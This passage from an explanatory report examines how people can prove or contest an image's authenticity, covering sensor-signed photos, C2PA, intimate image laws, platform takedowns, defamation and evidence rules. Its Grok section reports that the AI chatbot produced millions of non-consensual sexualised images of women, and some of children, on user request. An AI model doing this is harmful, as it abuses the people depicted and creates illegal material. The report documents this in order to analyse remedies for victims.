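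Apple released its version, Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Each camera sensor generates its own cryptographic key on the factory line and never releases the private half. When the owner selects Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state where its own software can't alter the pixels. It then signs the raw data as soon as it captures them. A separate security chip in the phone signs the few details that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom setting. By contrast, according to Apple (2026), systems that sign a photograph only after the phone has processed it are vulnerable to anyone who can tamper with the phone's software or feed it false pixels.

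The phone also collects proof of time. It regularly requests a signed time token from Apple, on average every 15 minutes, and keeps the latest one. After the photograph it requests another. Apple guarantees that the photograph was taken between the two:

last token before the photograph ≤ time of capture ≤ first token after it

Suppose someone photographs the teacher at her sister's wedding, and the two tokens are from 2.52 pm and 3.04 pm. If the fake supposedly shows her at school at three o'clock, and the wedding was an hour's drive away, the photograph is strong evidence against it. But a phone that is offline can add the second token later. If the venue had no signal between noon and six, the tokens could be six hours apart, and she could have been at the wedding for the photograph and at school at three.

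At this stage the file is what Apple calls a secure digital negative, and people can't view it as an ordinary picture. If the owner chooses to develop it, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that even its own staff can't see what they process. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the servers check both signatures, confirm that the sensor and the security chip belong to the same phone, and turn the data into a JPEG. Apple then signs the JPEG using two methods together, one of which should withstand future quantum computers. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's assurance that outside experts can examine the servers' software.

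The owner has an ordinary photograph they can edit freely and a reference image they can't edit, which still shows anything they remove from the photograph. This could help when a real photograph carries an AI watermark because of a small edit. Apple (2026) announced that a later update would add SynthID watermarks to most images edited with its AI tools. If the teacher used such a tool to remove a stranger from the wedding picture, a watermark checker might report AI involvement, but the reference image would show that only the stranger had been removed.

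Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, calls the feature a serious piece of engineering. He credits Apple with the most reliable method yet of showing that a photograph reflects reality, with keeping trust in the picture separate from the photographer's identity, and with preparing a response if the system fails. Apple can revoke one image or every image from a particular sensor. Its servers use an AI model to give each image a confidence score based on whether the data look like the output of a real Apple sensor. Apple keeps the model's workings secret, which Gregory finds defensible because publishing them would help attackers. But the secrecy would also make it hard for a photographer whose images lost their status to find out why.

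A camera that signs its photos can still photograph a fake image on a screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this problem soon after the launch, and Gregory notes that Apple's technical account doesn't specify whether its fraud checks cover it. To address the problem, Sony has tried recording depth. Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication* describes a test version that uses this data to show that the camera was facing a physical scene and not a flat picture. The teacher therefore couldn't rely entirely on a signature on the colleague's image, although few colleagues would go to the trouble of photographing a screen.

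### Would the right photograph be signed?

The owner has to select reference mode before taking the picture. It works only with the main camera on the back of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, so selfies from the front camera don't qualify. At launch, it wasn't available in China, and users in the European Union could develop and view reference images but not take them.

These limits matter a lot for the teacher, who had no reason to expect a fake and so no reason to choose a special mode at the wedding. A useful picture would also need to show her, so someone else would usually have taken it, on a phone she didn't choose.

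Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, does better in this respect. Its camera app attaches a C2PA record to every JPEG photograph by default, so a guest's Pixel would have signed the wedding picture automatically. According to Google's announcement, the phone uses a separate key for each picture, so that people can't link pictures through their signatures, and it can produce a trusted timestamp offline. However, the Pixel signs the photograph after processing, so its signature depends on more of the phone's software than Apple's sensor signature does. When researchers tested the Pixel 10 Pro, the location was not part of the protected data.

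The two systems also differ in who can check the result. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27*, written before the launch, lists Leica, Sony, Nikon, Canon and the Pixel 10 as users of the C2PA standard and warns that Apple's separate system could end up isolated from it. The head teacher can open a Pixel photograph in any C2PA validator. For checking reference images, Apple offers its Photos app and developer tools for its own operating systems, so a school that uses Windows may have to borrow an iPhone.

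For a dispute like the teacher's, I would rather have the Pixel's weaker signature on every photograph than Apple's stronger one on the few taken when someone had remembered to turn it on. A news agency sending a photographer to a war might reasonably prefer Apple's.

When the right photograph does have a signature, it is most useful for comparison with an edited fake. The owner can use it to answer the colleague's claim that the innocent version is the doctored one, because it shows that the innocent version came from a camera sensor, without relying on any website's dates. The owner should keep the ordinary photograph, the reference image and the negative. Gregory reports that once the owner has developed a negative, the phone moves it to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the owner restores it.

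The signature is far less useful against a wholly generated scene, because it shows only what one camera recorded during one interval. For example, even a hundred signed photographs of a wedding don't show that nothing happened in a classroom the day before.

### Could she sign everything and disown the rest?

A more ambitious plan is for a person to sign all her photographs and tell others to disbelieve any picture of her without a signature. This fails because other people also take real photographs of her, and those won't have her signature.

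Some arithmetic shows how badly it fails. Assume that fakes never carry a camera's signature, that the teacher signs every photograph she takes, and that no signature ever gets lost. Let *o* be the share of genuine photographs of her that other people take, and *s* the share of those that carry a signature. The likelihood ratio for an unsigned picture is then:

ratio = 1 / [*o* × (1 − *s*)]

If other people take 80% of the pictures and 5% of theirs are signed (invented figures), the ratio is about 1.3, and a head who began at 50% should move to about 57%. Even this overstates the change, because a picture of her drunk at school would almost certainly come from someone else's phone, which makes *o* close to 100%. The ratio then falls to 1.05, and the head moves only one percentage point, to 51%.

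The plan would also be easy to abuse. Someone who intended to misbehave could turn signing off first, then point to the missing signature.

Some researchers have tried putting the mark in the scene, where every camera would record it. In 2025 a team at Cornell University described a way to hide a code in tiny fluctuations in the light from ordinary lamps, so that any video shot under them contains it. A Columbia University team built VeriLight, a device that shines a faint, changing pattern near a person giving a speech. The pattern encodes features of the speaker's face and movements, which software can later compare with a video. In the team's own tests, VeriLight detected every falsified video.

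In theory, a wearable light would answer the objection about other people's cameras. But the Cornell and Columbia tests used lights installed at the scene, and they used video, where the signal can build up over many frames, while a single photograph records only an instant. There seem to be no published tests of a light that someone could wear all day. The wearer would also need to keep the light on at all times, because otherwise a picture without the signal might have been taken while it was off. The light would be least useful against fake nudes, since few people would wear it while undressed.

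### Life logs and alibis

If her own photographs can't rule out the scene, a record of where she was might. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, two American law professors, predicted a market for "immutable life logs". A paid service would track a customer's movements, surroundings and perhaps communications, and store the records so that nobody could change them. A customer who appeared in a fake could then produce a certified alibi. They expected the first buyers to be politicians, celebrities and others whose livelihood depends on a fragile reputation. They imagined the provider working with platforms and news organisations so that the customer could present the alibi before the fake had spread too far.

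Part of this service already exists, because phones and mobile networks record location. But these records show only roughly where a device was, and the teacher could have left her phone in a drawer. A better alibi combines several ordinary records, preferably ones that somebody else keeps, such as a card payment, a train ticket and a dentist's appointment. A receptionist who remembers her would also help. She should request the records early, since many services delete location data after a few months and shops record over their security footage much sooner.

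An alibi also depends on a specific claim about when the picture was taken. If the colleague says that it shows the classroom at one o'clock on 12 March, the dentist's records may be enough. If he says later that he isn't sure of the date, she needs an alibi for the whole term, but she spent most of it at school. A complete location log would support his account, because it would show her in the building on most days. A fake nude usually comes with no claim about when it was taken, so no log could refute it.

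A continuous video log would come closer to showing that the event never happened, but the loss of privacy would be enormous, as Chesney and Citron themselves worried. The provider would hold an extraordinary amount of information about its customers, and the power that comes with it. People who refused to buy the service would lose privacy too, because they would appear in their neighbours' logs. Chesney and Citron also warned of what the legal scholar Scott Peppet called the "unraveling of privacy": once enough people record themselves, others infer that anyone who doesn't must have something to hide, and the holdouts give in.

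Something similar could happen to the teacher on a small scale. If she shows the head her location for one lunch hour, he may ask to see the rest of the week. Refusing could look like an admission, even if she only wants to keep a clinic visit or a job interview at another school private.

### Who pays for the proof?

Even a single signed photograph can reveal more than its owner intended. A wedding picture with its location attached might show a stalker where the teacher's sister lives. Reference Image avoids part of this danger because it doesn't collect location to verify the picture. But without a recorded location, the picture is weaker as an alibi, since the viewer has to work out the place from what it shows.

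Identity is harder to protect. Masnick (2026) discusses a scenario from a WITNESS report in which a documentary maker's C2PA-enabled software asks for her name, email address and country when she installs it. She later films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to give it to reporters anonymously, but the provenance data could reveal who she is, even though she never used AI.

Apple designed its finished reference images so that an outside observer should not be able to tell whether two of them came from the same phone. The images carry Apple's signature and no credential for the photographer. Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, wrote that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone, but a reader pointed out that Apple's description rules this out for outsiders. Apple does keep a private record connecting each photograph's identifier to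 a sensor, which it needs for revocation. Photographers therefore have to trust Apple to guard that record, and a court might order the company to hand over part of it.

Sharing the undeveloped negative is riskier. Another reader of Schneier's blog quoted Apple's warning that a Reference mode photograph shared before development may include the phone's serial number and the full frame, even if the photographer zoomed in. Someone in a hurry to prove a point would be safer developing the picture first and sending only the result.

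The iPhone 18 Pro also starts at $1,199 in the United States, which is a lot to spend as a precaution against fakes. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, asks whether people in developing countries or poor neighbourhoods will have their real videos of official abuse dismissed as untrusted because they can't afford the latest devices. WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), which Gregory co-wrote, had already raised this among fourteen dilemmas for trusted capture tools. Its concerns included people with older or modified phones, the use of the tools for surveillance, and what viewers would conclude about a picture without the tick that others had.

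Wider adoption would ease some of these problems and worsen others. If 95% of other people's genuine photographs carried a signature, the ratio for an unsigned picture of the teacher would rise to 20, and a head who began 50% confident that the drunken picture was fake would become about 95% confident. But if her only picture from the wedding came from an aunt whose old phone couldn't sign it, the same reasoning would make him about 95% confident that the wedding picture was fake too.

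## Do laws and platforms require proof that the image is fake?

If the teacher's colleague had made a fake nude of her, she could ask a platform to remove it without proving that it was fake. Laws against intimate image abuse mostly depend on consent, whether the image is real or synthetic. The picture of her drunk in a classroom would be harder to deal with, because most of the legal claims she could bring depend on whether what it shows is true.

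### What intimate image laws cover

The main US federal law is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the consent of the person shown and requires platforms to remove them on request. The removal requirement covers any "intimate visual depiction", a term from a 2022 statute that includes uncovered genitals, uncovered female nipples and sexually explicit conduct. The Act counts "digital forgeries" as intimate visual depictions, so the person asking for removal doesn't have to establish whether the image is fake. This helps people who don't know, such as a woman who can't tell whether a former partner generated a nude of her or secretly filmed her.

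The criminal part does distinguish authentic images from forgeries. For an authentic image of an adult, the prosecutor must show that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person reasonably expected privacy when the image was made or obtained. For a forgery, the prosecutor must show that the person didn't consent to its publication. Both offences also require harm or an intention to cause it, and both carry up to two years in prison. A prosecutor who isn't sure whether an image is real may be able to charge both offences in the alternative, but must still prove one of them beyond reasonable doubt.

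In England and Wales, a single offence covers sharing both real and fake intimate images. Section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, in force since January 2024, applies to a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state. A computer-made image counts if it appears to be a photograph. Sharing is an offence if the person does not consent and the sharer does not reasonably believe that they do. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, notes that the offence extends to images of bodies in underwear or visible through wet or transparent clothing.

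A newer English offence does require the image to be fake. Since February 2026 it has been a crime to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody shares it. The image must look like a photograph of the person but be at least partly something else. The prosecutor therefore has to prove fabrication, and a stored prompt or an account log could be decisive.

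EU Directive 2024/1385, which member states must put into national law by 14 June 2027, has separate offences for real and fake images. The first covers publicly sharing images of a person's intimate parts or sexual activities. The second covers making or altering material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, then publicly sharing it. Both require a lack of consent and likely serious harm. The second doesn't mention intimate parts, so it may not cover a fake that shows the teacher naked but not doing anything sexual. A prosecutor could try the first offence instead, but the defence might argue that the intimate parts aren't hers. The directive sets only minimum rules, so a country can close this gap in its own law.

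The DEFIANCE Act, a US bill, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them. The Senate passed it unanimously in January 2026 and sent it to the House of Representatives. Anyone hoping to use it would need to check whether it has since become law.

### Would an obvious "AI" label matter?

Suppose the colleague stamps "AI" across the fake nude. Under the Take It Down Act, a digital forgery must be indistinguishable from an authentic image "when viewed as a whole by a reasonable person". He could argue that the stamp is part of the whole, so nobody would take the image for a photograph. A prosecutor could answer that the body still looks real and that writing on top of it changes nothing. The Act has no rule on labels that would settle this. If his argument succeeded, a visible label of the kind that transparency rules encourage would protect the person who published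 the abuse, though a watermark shouldn't have this effect.

Under the proposed DEFIANCE Act, an image remains a forgery even if a label, or the setting in which someone shares it, indicates that it isn't authentic.

| Law | Must someone show that the image is fake? | Effect of an obvious "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, removal by platforms | No | Probably none |
| Take It Down Act, forgery offence | Yes, the prosecutor | Disputable |
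| English sharing offence | No | Probably none if the image still looks like a photograph |
| English creation offence | Yes, the prosecutor | Probably none, for the same reason |
| EU directive, manipulated material | Yes, the prosecutor | Disputable, because the preamble describes deepfakes as falsely appearing authentic |
| DEFIANCE Act (bill) | Yes, the victim who sues | None, by express provision |

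### Asking a platform to remove an intimate image

Suppose the teacher lives in the United States and finds the fake nude on a social network. Under the Take It Down Act she, or someone she authorises, must send the platform a written request with:

- a physical or electronic signature;
- enough information to find the image, such as its web address;
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform to see this;
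- contact details.

She could write that the picture shows her, that she never agreed to its publication, and that she believes somebody made it with AI. The request would still be valid if she were wrong about the AI.

The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. It must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". A cropped copy isn't identical, and a recompressed one may not be either, so the teacher may have to report each version. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces this part of the Act, seems to expect somewhat more. Inside Privacy's *The Take It Down Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* quotes FTC guidance that platforms must find and remove duplicates, and should consider hashing (fingerprinting) to stop removed images from coming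 back. Under the same guidance, platforms should give each request a number and explain any refusal. The teacher should keep that number and note when she sent the request.

Finding the right form can take some effort. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reviewed 16 platforms in the week before the deadline of 19 May 2026, and found a way to report these images on all but Apple's App Store. The review did not check whether platforms acted on the reports. Some forms make people say which kind of image they are reporting. Google Search lets them say that the content "falsely portrays me", while Snapchat's closest category was about leaked nudes, which implies that the picture is real. A woman who picks the leaked category to get a fake removed may worry that she has admitted it is genuine. TikTok's online form covers explicit deepfakes whether or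 not the person consented, so a woman who convincingly claims that an image is fake could avoid having to argue about consent.

Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026), in *Mapping the Burden*, walked through the reporting process on seven platforms between February and May 2026. None defined consent. Meta accepts any one of three signs that an intimate image is non-consensual: a vengeful caption or comment, an independent source such as a police record, or a report from the person depicted, which can therefore be enough on its own. On TikTok and X, an image under review disappears only from the feed of the person who reported it.

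Harlan and colleagues want platforms to remove an image first and check afterwards, since leaving real abuse online does more harm than briefly hiding a lawful picture. The Act already encourages this, because a platform that removes material in good faith isn't liable if the material turns out to be lawful. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that this produces a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach. She worries about malicious reports against trans people and against sex workers who consented to their images. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for victims, has also criticised the Act's lack of safeguards against false complaints. The Act doesn't require an appeals process either. A low standard of proof helps the teacher, but also anyone who falsely claims to be the person in a picture.

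### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no process for making them. It also sent warning letters to twelve "nudify" sites. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that companies that fail to comply could face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC stated in the letters that they were not findings that anyone had broken the law.

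The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (September 2026) directs people to the complaints site if 48 hours pass with no removal or response. A complaint may lead the FTC to act against the platform, but the Act doesn't let the teacher sue the platform herself. Pfefferkorn expected enforcement to be politically uneven, with X facing few consequences because it is close to the administration.

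Harlan and colleagues report that the UK government plans to amend its Crime and Policing Bill to give platforms the same 48 hours.

### Matching an image without uploading it

A removal request covers one platform at a time. StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets an adult warn several platforms at once without sending the picture to any of them. Software on her phone or computer computes a fingerprint of the image she selects, and only the fingerprint leaves the device. Participating companies compare it with those of images on their services and check any matches against their own rules.

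For photographs, StopNCII uses a method from Meta called PDQ. It shrinks the image to a small grid of brightness values, measures how strongly 256 simple light-and-dark patterns appear in it, and records a 1 or a 0 for each, depending on whether that pattern is stronger or weaker than the median. The fingerprint is those 256 digits. The distance between two fingerprints is simply:

distance = number of positions, out of 256, at which the digits differ

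The digits for a recompressed copy of the fake nude might differ from the original's at ten of the 256 positions, while those for two unrelated pictures would typically differ at about 128. Meta suggests treating 31 or fewer differences as a match. The digits contain far too little information for anyone to reconstruct the photograph.

This calculation is the same for real and synthetic images, so the service works equally well for both. But the teacher needs a copy of the image, which she won't have if her colleague has only threatened to post it. Edited versions may not match the original's fingerprint. Harlan and colleagues point out that someone with an AI tool can quickly produce new variants from the same source photograph, and each would need its own fingerprint. StopNCII also wouldn't accept the drunken classroom picture, because it isn't intimate. People under 18 have a separate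 service, also named Take It Down, from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

### Copyright reports worked when consent reports didn't

Before the Act, platforms often had no legal duty to enforce their own rules against non-consensual nudity. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested how much this mattered on X. They generated nude images of five women who don't exist, used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that the faces matched no real person, and posted 50 copies from ten new accounts. They reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement.

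X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, after 20 hours on average. It removed none of the others in three weeks. It temporarily suspended all five accounts reported for copyright, and took no action against the other five.

The reports in the nudity group included the statement "This is a photo of me" and said that the woman did not consent. The reports in both groups didn't mention that the pictures were fake, so a failure to prove fakery can't explain the difference. X's form for non-consensual nudity required official identification, but the copyright form did not.

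The sample is smaller than it looks because X handled copyright reports in batches and removed all the copies of a given woman's picture within minutes of each other. If each woman counted as a single decision, X would have removed five out of five pictures reported for copyright and none of the five reported the other way. A split that extreme would still arise by chance only about once in 126 tries. The copyright reports were also longer, because a brief one had failed in a pretest and X had asked for more information. That might explain some of the speed, but it hardly explains three weeks of silence on the other reports.

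Copyright is a poor substitute for a law on consent. The photographer normally owns the rights, so the teacher could file a copyright report if the colleague had made the fake from her selfie, but the rights in her staff portrait probably belong to the school or its photographer. Either of them could file the report for her. The form requires a link to the original, so finding the source photograph is useful even though nobody needs it to prove the image is fake. X also sends the complaint, including the reporter's name and street address, to the person who posted the image, which could be dangerous for someone whose abuser doesn't know where she lives.

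X now has an option for reports under the Take It Down Act. Li told the University of Michigan's news service that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't" (Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*). If that is right, X should respond much faster to the new reports than to the old ones, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the removal test since May. Both Indicator and Harlan and colleagues examined forms and policies, which can improve without platforms removing more images.

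### Grok and the images everyone knew were fake

The provenance of the images that Grok posted in January 2026 was hardly in doubt. A user could reply to a woman's photograph on X and ask Grok's public account to undress her, and the altered picture would appear in the same thread. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out that fakes used to be made in one place and published in another, and that Grok merged the two steps. The thread could show the generator, the source photograph, the wording and time of the request, and the account that made it, which is more than most C2PA records would contain.

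*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. The New York Times used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of these images and another to classify the pictures as sexual or not, and journalists checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that at least 41% of all the images posted, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

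The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. Its count covered men and children as well as women, and included people in swimwear or underwear. It classed 65% of the sample as sexualised, which scales up to about three million images across the whole period. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated more than 23,000 overall. Allowing only for sampling error, that total could be from about 18,000 to 28,000. Both methods classified what the pictures showed, so neither count shows how many of the people had consented.

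On 5 January one woman replied "Immediately delete this" to a sexualised picture of herself and wrote that she hadn't given permission. A watermark or a detector would not have strengthened her complaint. She lacked a quick way to make X or xAI act, and the Take It Down Act's removal duty would not take effect for another four months.

The number of images fell when the companies restricted the generator. X limited Grok's image creation to paying users on 8 January, which Conger and colleagues report significantly reduced the number of images. The following week, X announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Its app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

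Abuse on X didn't stop. Fontana and colleagues examined about 50,000 public conversations from February and March in which Grok had produced an image. Using an AI model and human annotators, they found that around 3% contained non-consensual sexualised images of real people. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the people targeted. The 3% figure can't show how well the restrictions worked, because it isn't comparable with the January estimates, which counted individual images and used broader definitions.

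The legal definitions were another obstacle. Of the abusive conversations Fontana and colleagues found, 60% included a request to make the person's clothing more revealing, and 42% included a request to remove clothing or increase nudity. A picture altered to put a woman in a bikini usually shows nothing that the Take It Down Act counts as intimate, even when it is certain that Grok made it. The English offences cover more images because they include underwear, though they may not include ordinary swimwear. It is also uncertain who "published" these images under the American offence, since the user typed the request but Grok's account posted the result. The English offence of asking someone to create an intimate image fits that situation better.

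The people behind the accounts could sometimes be identified. CIR collected requests made to Grok during one hour on 7 January and listed at least a rough location for 16 of the 20 most active accounts, though the data it used can be unreliable. Techdirt reported in July that police had arrested several people for making sexual images of children with Grok, in some cases after X had reported them to NCMEC.

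Provenance would matter more once an image left X, for example if someone sent a Grok picture of the teacher to her school without the thread. A lack of provenance was not the obstacle to getting the original post removed.

### When the claim depends on what is true

The drunken classroom picture isn't intimate, so she can't rely on the removal duty or on StopNCII. Suppose the colleague posts it in a public group for local parents, with the caption "What she does at lunchtime". Her most obvious legal claim is defamation, the publication of something false that damages her reputation.

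In the United States, she would often have to prove that the accusation is false. In the leading case, *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), businessman Maurice Hepps sued over Philadelphia Inquirer articles that linked him to organised crime. Pennsylvania law required the newspaper to prove that its statements were true. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a private person suing a newspaper over a matter of public concern must prove the statements false. A teacher being drunk in front of pupils is plausibly such a matter. The majority accepted that some false accusations would go unpunished because nobody could prove them false. The Court left open whether the rule also protects defendants outside the media, but many states require plaintiffs to prove falsity anyway.

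She would have to show that she wasn't drunk in class, and proving that the picture is fake would help but wouldn't be enough by itself. If the colleague has no other evidence, adding her own testimony and that of a few pupils might be enough. She must also prove fault, which usually means at least carelessness. American courts disagree on whether teachers count as public officials. If her court decides that they do, she must show that he knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Proof that he made the picture himself would be strong evidence of that, so a prompt in his account could help her prove both falsity and fault.

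In England the law presumes that a defamatory accusation is false. Under the Defamation Act 2013, she must show that the post has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation. The colleague then has to prove that the accusation is substantially true. The picture is his evidence, so he would have to persuade the judge to rely on it, perhaps by producing the original file or explaining who took it. She could still use a watermark or her staff portrait to challenge the picture.

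If the evidence leaves the judge unable to decide whether she was drunk, she loses the American case. In the English case, his defence of truth fails, provided that she has shown serious harm. In either country, he could win even though the picture is fake if reliable witnesses confirmed that she had been drunk that day. In England, she also normally has only a year to sue and may be unable to afford the claim.

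A visible label matters much more in defamation than in intimate image law. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), a British Sunday paper had printed pictures showing the faces of two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* on the bodies of people having sex. The article explained that the pictures were fakes made without the actors' knowledge. The House of Lords rejected the actors' defamation claim because an ordinary reader of the whole article would not have believed they had posed. A clear caption could similarly protect the colleague, even if some parents looked only at the picture.

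### Privacy and likeness

Some American states also recognise "false light", a privacy claim for publicity that gives a highly offensive and false impression of someone. It doesn't require damage to reputation, so it could cover a fake that shows the teacher grieving at an invented funeral. But she would have to prove that the impression was false, and usually that the colleague knew this or was reckless about it. The claim also generally requires wide publicity, and a message to three colleagues wouldn't be enough. Several states, including New York and Texas, reject the claim.

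England's closest equivalent is misuse of private information. A court first decides whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, then weighs the person's privacy against the publisher's freedom of expression. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), the Court of Appeal treated the truth or falsity of the information as irrelevant to whether it was private. Moosavian (2026) argues in *Saving ‘Souls’?* that if the claim covers false words, it must logically cover false images too. But she says the courts first need to settle how strongly English law protects a person's image. She also wants judges to consider whether a picture is satirical or clearly fictional, which would give a label some weight.

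Under this approach, a fake nude of the teacher would give her a strong claim, and she wouldn't have to prove that it was fake. The classroom picture would give her a weaker claim, because people expect less privacy in front of a class and the colleague could argue that parents have a legitimate interest in a teacher's sobriety. That argument would be much weaker if she showed that he had invented the scene.

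A right over one's own likeness might suit her better. In the United States, such rights mainly protect the commercial use of a person's name or face, so they offer little help against a colleague who isn't using the image commercially. In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a broader right under copyright law, which would let people object when realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice are shared publicly without their consent. The proposal covers non-sexual images and doesn't require damage to reputation, but it makes exceptions for satire and parody. It was planned to take effect on 31 March 2026, though anyone relying on it would need to check whether parliament has enacted it and in what form.

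Under that proposal, the teacher could object to the classroom picture without first proving that she was sober. But the right applies only to imitations, so if the colleague insisted that the picture was an ordinary photograph, the teacher would probably still need evidence that it was fake.

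## How do courts decide whether an image is genuine, and who bears the burden?

Suppose the school dismisses the teacher over the classroom picture, and the dispute reaches an American court. What anyone has to prove about the picture depends on who offers it as evidence and what they claim it is. The teacher could be in one of three positions.

If she sues the colleague for making the fake, she offers the picture as evidence herself. She has to show that it is what she claims it is, which here means only that it is the picture he posted. A witness who saw the post, or a saved copy of the page, should be enough. She may have to prove later that the picture is fake, but not to get it admitted.

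If she sues the school over her dismissal, the school may offer the picture as proof that she was drunk. The school then has to authenticate it, and she wants to keep it out. A parent is in the same position when a former partner offers a fake image in a custody case.

She may also offer a genuine image as evidence, such as the photograph of her at her sister's wedding. If the school's lawyer calls it AI-generated, she has to authenticate it. Any rule that makes it harder to use a fake against her could also make it harder for her to use this photograph.

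### The low threshold in Rule 901

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states follow in some form, requires the party offering an item to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is genuine. The judge doesn't decide whether the picture is genuine, only whether a reasonable juror could. In a jury trial over the teacher's dismissal, the steps would be roughly these:

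1. The school offers the picture and calls the colleague, who testifies that he took it in her classroom.
2. The teacher objects. If she doesn't do so in time, the picture will normally come in.
3. The judge asks whether a reasonable juror could believe the colleague. The answer is probably yes, even if the judge doesn't believe him.
4. The jury sees the picture, hears her evidence that it is fake, and decides whether to believe it.

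One witness willing to lie can therefore get a fake image in front of a jury. The teacher can also ask the judge to exclude it under Rule 403, which allows exclusion when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the image's value as evidence. Even if the judge admits the image, the same side still bears the burden of proof in the case as a whole.

In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026), three scholars at Florida State University point out that this system assumes judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic, or at least recognise when they can't.

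Many disputes never reach a jury. In a custody case, the judge usually decides both whether to admit a picture and whether to believe it, so a judge who excludes a fake has still seen it. Arbitrators and school disciplinary panels often don't apply formal evidence rules. Emergency hearings may be the most dangerous, because the accused person may not be there to object. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice, make a threatening recording and take it to any courthouse. He expected the judge to sign a restraining order "every single time".

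### Two courtrooms, two kinds of mistake

In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in California, the plaintiffs submitted videos that supposedly showed a witness giving her account. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with an authentic video of the same woman. In the disputed videos, the witness spoke in a monotone, chose odd words and didn't pause where people normally do, and her mouth didn't match the sound. One video's metadata listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, but the plaintiffs' explanation required features that only an iPhone 15 or later has. The plaintiffs also submitted doorbell camera pictures in which a man appeared in colour against a black-and-white background.

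Kolakowski found that the videos were deepfakes and, as punishment, dismissed the whole case. She didn't need a detector or an expert. She remained suspicious of other exhibits, but wrote that the court "does not have the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. Daniel Capra, a law professor who advises the committee that drafts federal evidence rules, called the fakes some of the worst ever, so a better fake might have got through.

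In the other case, the mistake was believing a claim that a video was fake. Police in Pennsylvania arrested Raffaela Spone in March 2021, and prosecutors accused her of creating a deepfake video of a girl vaping to harass her daughter's cheerleading rivals. The girl had told police that the video was fake. Rebecca Delfino reports in *Deepfakes on Trial* (2023) that the lead officer had concluded the same just by looking at it. Outside experts thought the video appeared authentic, though its quality was too poor for a firm conclusion.

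Prosecutors dropped the deepfake allegation in May 2021. According to Spone's lawyer, a detective testified two months later that the police had no evidence that anyone had faked the video. By then Spone had received death threats, and news outlets around the world had covered the story. A jury convicted her of harassment in 2022, but the charges no longer depended on the deepfake claim.

The depicted person's word may be enough for a platform to remove an intimate image, but the Pennsylvania case shows why a criminal charge needs more evidence. It also shows that an early, informal opinion about a video can cause harm long before a judge applies Rule 901.

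### Does the party offering an image have to rule out AI?

Two state supreme courts gave nearly opposite answers in 2026. Both cases involved videos of sexual abuse.

In *Matter of M.S.*, New York's highest court voted four to three to reject videos that appeared to show an adult abusing a child. A witness had matched the furniture in the videos to the real room, but the majority gave this no weight because most fakes use details from real places. It also noted that someone who had held the videos had technical skills. The dissenting judges objected that nobody had produced any evidence of fakery. One of them, Judge Troutman, asked how a party could answer a baseless accusation if circumstantial evidence no longer counted.

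The Iowa case, *State v. Amyda*, began when a woman received a video of someone abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that recorded the video. The defendant argued that the video could be a deepfake, but he offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated it (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). The Iowa Supreme Court held that her testimony was enough and upheld his conviction.

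New York's approach would help the teacher keep out the classroom picture, since the school could no longer rely on a matching whiteboard. The same approach might have left the woman in Iowa without her main evidence. Like the teacher, she was a person depicted, but she needed the court to accept the video as real.

### A draft rule with a shifting burden

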